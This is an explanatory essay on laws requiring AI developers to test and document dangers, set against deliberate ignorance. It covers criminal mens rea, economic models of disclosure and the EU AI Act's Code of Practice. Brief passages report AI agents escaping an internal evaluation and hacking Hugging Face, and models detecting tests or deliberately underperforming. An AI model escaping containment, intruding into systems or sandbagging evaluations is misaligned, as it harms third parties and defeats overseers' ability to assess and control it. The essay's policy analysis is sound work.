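# Mandatory AI testing and documentation as a remedy for deliberate ignorance

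## What does it mean for an AI developer to choose not to know?

Mandatory testing and documentation laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to test them for dangers, record the findings, or share some of the findings with the state or the public. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 each require some mix of these. Part of the case for such laws is the worry that a developer may choose not to know about a danger, by avoiding tests or written findings so that nobody can later prove it knew. Courts punish a harm more or less severely depending on what the defendant knew beforehand, so a developer that does this is harder to hold responsible if harm occurs.

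Suppose a laboratory is six weeks from releasing a new model, and two staff biologists who have tried a late version suspect it could help someone with ordinary undergraduate training get much of the way to a biological weapon. The laboratory could find out, at least roughly, by paying outside virologists to run a trial that compares plans made by volunteers with and without the model's help. If the model makes no difference, the laboratory has lost some money and a few weeks. If it makes a large difference, the laboratory must delay the release or build safeguards, and it also has a written record of the danger. The chief executive thinks it over and decides not to commission the trial. If someone later uses the model to make a weapon, she can truthfully say the company never knew the model could do that.

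Some developers have faced a version of this choice and tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) collected some of the companies' own statements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations put its models close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic disclosed that it had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A developer can be uncertain, as Anthropic was, and still take a suspicion seriously. Ignorance becomes a strategy when the developer prefers not to know and carries on as though the suspicion did not exist. Still, much of this testing has been optional. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described outside safety testing before release as dependent on the companies' voluntary cooperation.

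### Not testing and not writing down

The chief executive in the example avoided a test. She could instead have allowed it and told everyone involved to keep no written record, with results given by phone and a meeting held without minutes. The company would then know the result, but the only record would be the memories of perhaps a dozen people, and a prosecutor or a bereaved family would have to obtain it from them years later.

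These two forms of the strategy call for different laws. A testing duty addresses a refusal to test by legally requiring the maker to evaluate its product for danger, whether or not it wants to know. A refusal to write findings down requires a duty to record them and keep the record. A disclosure duty, which obliges a company to reveal what it knows, addresses neither problem on its own, because a company with no findings has nothing to reveal, and having to reveal whatever a test shows gives it another reason not to run the test.

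The tobacco industry's history could lead an unscrupulous company to conclude that it should avoid researching its products' risks, or at least avoid keeping records of the research. Internal documents show that tobacco companies' own research had confirmed the harm of smoking while the companies paid for public statements of doubt. The lawsuits that exposed the deception ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the industry an estimated $200 to $240 billion over the settlement's first 25 years. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming fairly accurately while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues recount both cases and conclude that companies should open up their risk research and that outsiders should verify it. They add that they do not attribute the same motives to AI developers.

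### The ladder of mental states

What the chief executive gains from not knowing depends on which state of mind her opponents have to prove. American criminal law roughly ranks these states by culpability. In *Mens Rea*, a survey for the Congressional Research Service, Foster (2021) describes how the Model Penal Code of 1962, a model statute on which many states drew, reduced nearly eighty overlapping terms to five levels. The Code includes wilful blindness within knowledge, but it needs its own level here because it is the doctrine that deals directly with chosen ignorance. Congress never adopted the Code's scheme wholesale, and federal requirements still vary between offences.

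| State of mind | Plain meaning | The laboratory in the example | Does ignorance help the defendant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the harm | Releases the model so that someone will build a weapon | Yes, though hardly anyone would allege this |
| Knowledge | Is aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result | Has the trial's bad result and releases anyway | Yes |
| Wilful blindness | Thinks the fact highly probable and takes steps not to confirm it | Cancels the trial because it expects a bad result | No, if the prosecutor can prove both the belief and the steps |
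| Recklessness | Is aware of a substantial, unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | Hears the biologists' warning and releases without checking | Only if the ignorance is real, or nobody can disprove it |
| Negligence | Is unaware of such a risk but should be aware | Never thinks about biology, though a careful developer would | No, the ignorance is the fault |
| Strict liability | State of mind is irrelevant | Misses a required test or report, for whatever reason | No |

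The higher levels of culpability are harder to prove than they seem. Under the definition in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), a person causes a harm knowingly only if he is aware that it is practically certain to result from his conduct. Even a disastrous test result would not make any particular attack practically certain. It would establish a fact about the model, and the Model Penal Code sets a lower bar for knowing a fact than for knowing a result, requiring only awareness of a high probability. The legal risk that a test result creates therefore depends a good deal on how legislators write the offence. A crime of knowingly causing deaths would rarely apply to a developer, but proving a crime of releasing a model that one knows to have a dangerous capability would depend on the very document that the chief executive declined to create.

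In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, opinion on FindLaw), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough. It is uncertain whether the laboratory meets this test. If the chief executive expected the trial to go badly and cancelled a booking for that reason, a jury could find that she met both requirements, much as it could with the manufacturer in *Global-Tech*, which hired a lawyer to check for patents and did not tell him that it had copied a rival's deep fryer. If she put the odds of a bad result at one in five, or never got round to commissioning a trial, the doctrine probably does not apply to her. A defence lawyer will also offer respectable reasons for not testing, such as the cost and the immaturity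 of the available tests, whether or not they were the real ones.

Recklessness should worry her more. It can involve a risk that is far from likely to cause harm; in *Borden* the U.S. Supreme Court gave speeding through a crowded area as an example. If the two biologists told her of their suspicion, she may already know enough to be reckless. Skipping the trial keeps the suspicion from becoming knowledge, but she is still aware of it. She can argue that the risk was justifiable, or that she behaved as other developers do, but her best defence is that nobody can prove the conversation took place. Avoiding written records therefore protects a developer from a finding of recklessness more than skipping tests does, and a developer that only skips tests is still exposed.

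Ignorance alone is no defence under the lower standards of fault, negligence and strict liability. A defendant is negligent if she failed to perceive a risk that she should have perceived. Civil courts have a related doctrine, constructive knowledge, which treats a company as knowing what reasonable care would have revealed. But few federal crimes are based on negligence, and Foster quotes the Supreme Court in *Elonis v. United States* (2015) on its long reluctance to read such a standard into criminal statutes. Strict liability is even more limited in criminal law. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, observes that the Court has largely confined it to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties.

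### Why personal criminal charges raise the stakes

Choosing not to know therefore helps a company little in an ordinary negligence suit, and it pays whatever the court awards. It can help more with serious crimes. When a federal criminal statute doesn't specify a state of mind, courts ordinarily presume that Congress meant to require one, and Foster reports that this typically means at least knowledge of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. Ignorance helps an executive who faces prison more than any other defendant, and she also decides whether to pay for the test. Exceptions include *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), in which, as Slabe recounts, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers without requiring that they had known of their employees' violations, though an officer could avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent them.

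The issue became practical in July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who gain access intentionally or knowingly. The Common Dreams opinion piece *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* illustrates the loophole with an imagined company's excuse, "Sorry, we had no idea it was going to do that."

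Legislators have since proposed to close this gap. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. A few days earlier, Hawley had talked of charging companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to build reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The bill as announced goes further, making a developer without such safeguards liable if it "knew, or had reason to know" of the agent's hacking capabilities (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A developer that skipped the relevant test would have a defence under Hawley's earlier wording, but under the bill's wording a couple of worried employees may be enough to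 give it reason to know. The bill is more lenient towards operators, the businesses that run agents, which are liable only if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage.

Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. A separate bill from Bernie Sanders would pause advanced AI development and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. These are proposals, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. But executives deciding today what to test and record have to consider what the law may be when a harm comes to light.

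Slabe would remove knowledge as an element of the offence. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it. The company could then avoid conviction only by proving that it took reasonable precautions, and a company that had never tested its system would have little evidence of that. He thinks strict liability is acceptable for lesser breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a system without a required audit.

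That last suggestion points to the simplest way to enforce a testing duty. The prosecutor would need to show only that the required test is missing, not what anyone knew about biology. But if the company would be fined for a missing test, while the chief executive could go to prison for releasing a model after a documented bad result, she may well prefer to skip the test and accept the fine.

### Five duties

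The word "documentation" is often used for several duties that can exist without one another. A duty to test would require the laboratory to run the biological trial. A duty to record would require it to write down the method and the result, and a duty to retain would stop it from deleting the file once the model was on the market. A duty to publish would require it to make some version of the findings public. A duty to report would require it to send the findings, or news of an accident, to a public authority.

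Existing laws combine these duties differently. The EU AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation on design, testing and risks for regulators, which is largely a duty to record and retain information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model and to report critical safety incidents. Publishing and reporting are both disclosure duties, which can only pass on information that testing and recording have produced.

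Log retention deserves more attention than it gets. Slabe recounts that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own evaluation runs and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before. A developer that had deleted its logs could have ordered the same review in good faith and found nothing.

### Two objections

Even if all of this is right, compelled documents may not contain much. A developer may produce a sanitized document, worded or selected to meet the duty while leaving out the damaging findings. In the example, the virologists run their trial and the volunteers do alarmingly well, but the laboratory files a summary of only the parts of the work where the model made no difference. Or the developer may produce a perfunctory document, which meets the form of the duty with little or no real assessment behind it. Here the laboratory spends an afternoon putting forty multiple-choice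 questions on biology to the model and files the score.

Sanitized and perfunctory documents leave the developer in different positions. When a developer sanitizes a document, some people know the truth, and emails or drafts may record it, so the developer has actual knowledge and is hiding it. A perfunctory document lets the developer continue to avoid knowing while staying within the law. A leak or a search of the files would turn up no suppressed finding, because nobody made one.

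Perfunctory testing is also hard to tell from honest testing with poor tools. Axios reported that testers complained of short testing windows and limited access to models, and noted that many frontier models have outgrown the existing cyber benchmarks. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues had already cited evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the risk that a test will understate the harm a model could do in use. A regulator who receives a thin report on biological risk may be unable to tell whether the laboratory tried to assess that risk.

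## Why is a duty to disclose not enough without a duty to test?

A disclosure duty can discourage a company from testing its product for danger. In an early formal model of this effect, *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that sellers test their product and publish the results when they are free to keep quiet, and decline to do so only if the law requires disclosure. They decline because of what buyers conclude when a seller says nothing, not to save money, since the test in the model is free.

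### What buyers make of silence

If every owner selling a used car has an inspection report and can choose whether to show it, the owner of the best car will show hers. Buyers then know that the other cars are worse than that one, so they offer less for any car without a report on display. This gives the owner of the second-best car a reason to show his report too, and the process continues until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it runs its course, buyers learn the quality of every car without a law requiring disclosure, because they treat a withheld report as evidence of a bad car.

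Unravelling requires buyers to be sure that every owner has a report. If some owners never had their cars inspected, an owner with a bad report can pass for one of them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this possibility in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Firms with bad results stay silent, and buyers can't tell them apart from firms that never tested. Buyers still value a silent firm's product somewhat less, since the firm may be hiding something, and a firm can avoid this discount only by testing and getting a good result.

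If firms obey a disclosure law, any firm with a bad result publishes it, so a firm that has published nothing must not have tested and has nothing to disclose. Buyers then no longer have reason to suspect that it is hiding a bad result, and they treat its product as average. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) describes something similar in capital markets, where the risk of being sued for hiding bad news leads firms to publish less good news. The paper still suggests that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

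### A worked example

Suppose a firm's product is safe with probability 0.8 and dangerous otherwise. Buyers would pay 110 if they knew it was safe and 60 if they knew it was dangerous. Nobody, including the firm, can tell which it is without a test that costs 2. The average value is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 60 = 100.

Under a disclosure duty alone, a firm that tests must publish the result. It then gets a price of 110 or 60, which averages 100, and has 98 on average after paying for the test. A firm that does not test gets 100, because buyers correctly infer from its silence that it has not tested. The firm therefore does not test, since testing would cost 2 without raising its average price.

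If disclosure is voluntary instead, buyers assume that a silent firm is hiding a bad result and offer 60. Testing still yields 98, so the firm tests.

Buyers might instead trust a silent firm and offer it the full 100. But then the firm could test in private, publish a good result and sell for 110, or hide a bad one and still get 100. It would test, because it could expect 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100 − 2 = 106, which is more than 100. Once buyers realised that every firm was doing this, they would stop paying silent firms 100. The firm ends up 2 better off under the disclosure duty than under voluntary disclosure, because it no longer has to run a test to show that it isn't hiding a bad result.

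None of this shows that testing is worth its cost. If every buyer would buy the product either way, the test only changes who gains and who loses. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes mere foreknowledge from information that can raise the value of the thing sold. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Testing an AI model can provide more than foreknowledge, because a developer that finds a danger before release can add safeguards or hold the model back.

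The example also overstates how much a disclosure duty discourages testing, because it assumes that all buyers are alike, which leaves the firm no use for a test result. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers differ, and a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. Testing is therefore still worth something to the firm when disclosure is compulsory, though always less than when it is voluntary.

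They show with numerical examples that either rule can be better for society. In one example, nine buyers in ten value a product at 5 and the rest at 7, and the harm it does them is 4 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 6. Half the firms can test for 0.2 and the other half for 1. Under compulsory disclosure a test is worth only 0.175 to a firm, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure it is worth 0.218, so the firms with the cheaper test run it. Buyers can't tell which silent firms are hiding a bad result, and 57% of them never tested, so silence raises buyers' estimate of the harm only from 5.5 to 5.71. Welfare is slightly higher under voluntary disclosure, at 0.163 against 0.15, because some buyers learn that a product is less harmful than they feared. But if the probability of the low harm is 0.8, the same firms test under both rules, and welfare is higher under compulsory disclosure,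 at 0.79 against 0.70, because buyers learn the bad results too.

### Adding a cost of knowing

So far a bad result has only lowered the price the firm receives. The chief executive who declined to commission the biology trial also risked a delayed release and a written record that a prosecutor could use. Suppose the firm loses a further 50 in these ways if the test finds danger. The probability of danger is 0.2, so testing adds an expected loss of 10.

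A disclosure duty lowers the payoff from testing to 88 but leaves the payoff from not testing at 100, which widens the gap from 2 to 12.

Voluntary disclosure also becomes less reliable. If buyers are suspicious and offer a silent firm 60, the firm still tests, because testing brings in 88. If they are trusting and offer 100, secret testing now brings in only 96 instead of 106, so the firm prefers not to test. This time the trust can last, because no firm has tested and so none has a result to hide. Firms test when buyers offer a silent firm less than 95 and don't when buyers offer more, so the same market could settle into either testing or not testing.

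### How large must the penalty be?

A testing duty penalizes the firm for skipping the test. Skipping saves the firm 12, of which 2 is the cost of the test and 10 is the expected cost of knowing, so the duty works only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than 12. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the penalty must exceed 120, which is more than the product is worth even when it is safe.

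Most of that figure comes from the cost of knowing. Without it, a penalty just above 20 would be enough at the same rate of detection. If a legislature doubled the cost of knowing to 100, perhaps by adding prison terms for executives who release a model they know to be dangerous, the penalty for not testing would have to rise from 120 to 220.

The example also assumes that the firm initially knows no more about the danger than its buyers do, but two worried biologists had warned the chief executive. Suppose their warning leads her to put the chance of danger at 0.5, while buyers, who have not heard it, still pay 100 for an untested product. Testing and publishing would yield an average price of 85. Subtracting 2 for the test and 25 for the expected cost of knowing leaves 58, so she gains 42 by not testing.

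| Chance that the authorities catch a firm that skips the test | Penalty needed if the firm puts the chance of danger at 0.2 | Penalty needed if the firm puts it at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 13 | about 47 |
| 50% | 24 | 84 |
| 10% | 120 | 420 |
| 2% | 600 | 2,100 |

So a penalty large enough to make an ordinary firm test may not be enough for the firm with the strongest suspicions, whose test the public most needs. Buyers may partly correct for this. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if firms start with different beliefs about their own products, buyers will infer that a product has above-average risk when its maker decides not to test it. Still, private suspicion weakens the case for relying on disclosure alone. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* reports that compulsory disclosure leads to the best outcome when buyer and seller start out equally informed, but not when the seller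 already knows more before investigating.

The fines in the European and American laws have to be judged against a threshold of this kind, and which row of the table applies depends on the offence. A regulator can spot a missing test by asking for the file, but a perfunctory test is much harder to spot. A firm that faces a near-certain fine for running no test, and a 2% chance of a fine for running a perfunctory one, will run the perfunctory test.

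Letting firms choose their own tests would probably not help. *Test Design* finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate the market, and that a social planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. But a legislator who specifies the test has to know what to look for. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples of how narrow these duties can be. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but need not test them with a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test whether the smoke is toxic.

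### Charging for the harm instead

A legislature could also remove the extra cost of knowing about a danger. In the example, the firm pays the 50 only if it has tested and found danger. If it had to pay 50 for every dangerous product, tested or not, its expected cost of 10 would be the same whether or not it tested. Skipping the test would then save only 2, and a firm that could use the result to prevent some of the harm would often test without a duty to do so.

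Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, makes roughly this argument for strict liability. A company that must pay for any harm it causes wants to know how much harm is likely so that it can decide how much care to take. Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to gather the socially right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, companies have the right incentive to investigate if courts expect a careful company to have done so, but they may investigate too much or too little if courts look only at the precautions they took.

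The liability rule also affects whether disclosure matters. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers under strict liability know that the firm will compensate them for any harm, so they don't care about the risk and compulsory disclosure makes no difference. Under negligence, a firm that takes due care pays nothing, so buyers do care about the risk, and a duty to disclose can discourage testing just as it can without liability.

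Insurance can weaken the incentive that strict liability gives companies to learn about their risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that a risk-averse company may prefer to stay ignorant if it can buy insurance. If it investigates, it may learn that it is a bad risk, and a policy bought beforehand covers it against that possibility as well as against accidents. The analysis excludes non-monetary penalties, such as prison, because nobody can insure against them. However, prison mainly threatens executives who knew of the danger. Strict liability is also weaker when the harm is catastrophic, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns.

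### Where AI differs from the models

All the arguments for voluntary disclosure depend on buyers paying less for a dangerous product because it may hurt them. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought anything from the developer. Suppose customers pay 110 for the model whether or not it is dangerous to strangers. An untested model brings in 110. A tested one brings in 98, after subtracting 2 for the test and the expected cost of 10 from knowing the result. The developer doesn't test, whether disclosure is voluntary or compulsory, because customers won't pay less if it discloses nothing. The difference is still 12, so the condition for a testing duty is the same as before. For harms to third parties, a testing duty is therefore the only one of the three rules that can get the developer to test.

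Customers bear some of the risks themselves. A bank that lets an AI agent operate on its own accounts has good reason to ask what tests the developer ran, so market pressure may help with risks of that sort. An ordinary subscriber is less likely to notice when a developer's release documents leave out biology. Subscribers who don't notice behave like the trusting buyers in the example, who pay full price even when the seller discloses nothing.

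The models also assume that tests are conclusive. A firm in Polinsky and Shavell's model pays for a test, learns the exact expected harm and can prove it to buyers. A trial with volunteers would give the laboratory a vaguer result, which its lawyers and its critics could interpret differently. An ambiguous result is weaker evidence against the company, so learning it is less risky. But it is also less useful to everyone else, and a developer with a duty to disclose has some freedom to publish the more favorable interpretation.

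Finally, a disclosure duty is enforceable only if the state can find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that it at least sometimes can, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* likewise models an investigator who catches only some of the sellers who withhold information. The investigator's job is much harder when a laboratory avoids putting its results in writing.

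## What must developers test and document under the EU AI Act?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developers of the most capable AI models to test them for large-scale dangers, whether or not they want to know the results. This duty covers only a handful of companies. The Act sets a longer list of duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, and AI that performs a safety function in regulated products such as medical devices. A "provider" under the Act is a company that develops a model or system and puts it on the European market.

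### High-risk systems

Article 9 requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. The company must list the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as the risk that the software marks down women who have taken a career break. It must estimate how serious these risks are, both when employers use the software as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. It must then take measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the software before selling it, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, so that it can't decide what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

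Article 11 requires the company to draw up technical documentation before the product goes on sale and to keep it current. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, such as the system's design, its training data, its foreseeable unintended outcomes and the testing procedures. The documentation must also include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A company that would rather not know its test results has reason to dislike the signatures, because they tie each result to a named person and a date.

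Article 12 requires the software to be able to record events automatically while it runs. The company must keep these logs for at least six months under Article 19, while Article 18 requires it to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. If a rejected applicant's lawyer notices a pattern after two years, the company should still have its test reports but may have deleted the record of what the software did.

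None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now take effect on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Omnibus also exempts systems already on the market by those dates, until the provider significantly changes their design. A single earlier sale qualifies a system, so if the company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can go on selling the same software to private employers for years without ever doing the Article 9 assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that later finds a flaw may hesitate to fix it, since a large enough fix would make all the duties apply.

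The Omnibus allows developers of AI outside the high-risk list to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to look for bias, but it explicitly does not require them to look for bias.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluation. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

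Article 53 mainly requires providers to keep records. It does not require them to test for any particular danger, so a provider that has never examined whether its model could help someone make biological weapons can comply with documentation that doesn't mention them.

Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (CSET, 2025). The evaluation must reflect the state of the art and include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave harmfully. Providers must document this testing, and Annex XI requires the documentation to describe the evaluation methods and results.

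Unlike a disclosure duty, Article 55 makes failing to evaluate a model a breach in itself. The Commission doesn't have to show that the provider suspected anything or that anyone was harmed. In 2025 many developers were doing less than Article 55 requires. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not defer the rules.

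Article 55 does not mention biology or say how thoroughly a provider must test. A provider could run respectable tests on hacking, skip biology and argue that it had evaluated its model.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice makes that argument much harder for companies that sign it. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk.

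A laboratory that has signed the Code of Practice must first write a framework for assessing and managing systemic risk in all its models. For each main risk, the framework defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The laboratory must also estimate when it expects to have a model that passes the highest tier it has reached so far. A company that has predicted in writing that its models will be able to help novices with biological weapons by next spring can't easily claim later that the danger came as a surprise. The laboratory must settle the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

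Next it identifies the risks of the particular model. Signatories must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. For every risk on their list, they write scenarios of how it could cause harm, evaluate the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable with a safety margin. Otherwise they must add safeguards or hold the model back, and then assess the risks again.

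The laboratory records the results in a Model Report, which it must give the AI Office by the day of release. The report explains in detail why the laboratory considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would stop being acceptable. It includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples make it harder to present a bad test as a good one, and the AI Office can ask for more of them.

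A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. Until then, it must supply an interim version that gives its reasons for releasing the model but need not include the test results. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees its biology test results.

The laboratory also needs qualified outside evaluators who don't depend on it financially. It can do without them if the model is no more dangerous than one that already counts as safe, or if it started looking early and found nobody suitable. It must justify either exception in the Model Report, and if it found nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code suggests 20 business days for a public call for evaluators and the same for most evaluations. Together these would take eight weeks,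 so a laboratory that first considered biological risks six weeks before release would not have time for both.

After release, the laboratory generally has to update the Model Report for its most capable models every six months. It must also normally give outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

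If the model contributes to a serious incident, the company has between two and 15 days to report it, depending on the type of harm. The deadline is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the news and social media, which makes it harder to benefit from paying no attention. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

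### Who has signed

Euronews (2025) counted some 26 companies among the first to sign the Code. The updated list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

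The chapter doesn't affect most of the signatories because they are too small. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updates it.

A company that hasn't signed a code of practice is still bound by Article 55 and must show compliance in another way. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either, since the Omnibus states that codes of practice do not give a presumption of conformity, contrary to what CSET had written.

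### How much choice the provider keeps

The Code lists human uplift studies, such as the biology trial, as one possible method alongside question sets, benchmarks and red-teaming. The laboratory's chief executive would not have to commission the trial if she chose another method that suited the model and the risk.

The Code requires evaluations that other researchers could reproduce and that show something about how the model behaves outside the test. A developer could not meet this standard by putting forty multiple-choice questions to the model in an afternoon. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would, and they must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of biology, and it needs enough time, computing power and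 access to the model.

These requirements depend heavily on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate". The company applies them first, and the AI Office can only disagree afterwards. A non-signatory has even more discretion, because it can propose its own interpretation of "state of the art".

The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET thinks it is important that companies must set their thresholds in advance, so that they can't adjust them when a launch is at stake. This gives some protection, but a company can still revise its framework, and the Code does not expressly forbid raising a threshold. The company would have to explain the change in writing and send the new version to the AI Office, which makes it difficult to raise a threshold quietly.

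The exemption for models no more dangerous than an existing one can reward deliberate ignorance. The existing model can serve as the safe point of comparison simply because it was on the market before July 2025, provided the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company that never looked hard at that model is less likely to have such grounds. This matters little for the most capable new models, because the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It could matter for cheaper models that match last year's best.

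The timing of these requirements leaves another gap. The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market, but only lighter checks, which can be automated, earlier in development. A model can do damage before its Model Report is due, as happened in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal evaluation.

### Who sees the file

For most high-risk systems, the company keeps the documentation, and nobody else has to read it unless an authority asks for it. Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside body to check them before sale, so the maker of the hiring software assesses its own product.

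The company sends the Model Report to the AI Office without being asked and may redact it only where national security law requires. It keeps more detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years in case the Office requests them. How well the Office can use these documents depends on its staff. In 2025 the Code's lead drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to recruit more technical experts.

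The public sees far less, because Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, in particular trade secrets and source code. The Code confirms that this covers what signatories submit. A finding that a model can help someone build a weapon isn't obviously a trade secret, but the report containing it will include many. Safety is also a good reason not to publish the details.

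Article 78 does not stop the company from publishing the finding. But the Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this for greatly reducing public scrutiny. A bereaved family is more likely to learn about the danger from an outside researcher who tested the model after release than from anything the Act requires the company to publish.

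The European Union's Omnibus adds rules for AI products that the AI Office supervises directly, such as many chatbots whose makers also built the underlying model. The Office may use the information it collects under its investigative powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. If it finds a breach, it must publish its decision, including the company's name and any penalty.

### What a missing or misleading file costs

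Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This maximum applies whether the provider breaches Article 55, ignores a formal request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Since negligence is enough, not knowing about the danger would be little defence.

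Under Article 99, a company that fails to test or document a high-risk system can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, while one that misleads an authority requesting information can be fined only up to 1% or €7.5 million. But a company whose documentation is false has probably also breached Article 11, and so risks the higher fine.

For the products it supervises directly, the AI Office can begin with a simple request for information. A company is free to ignore the request, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. The Office can also demand the information by formal decision. The company can then be fined for an incomplete answer too, and if it still refuses, it may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

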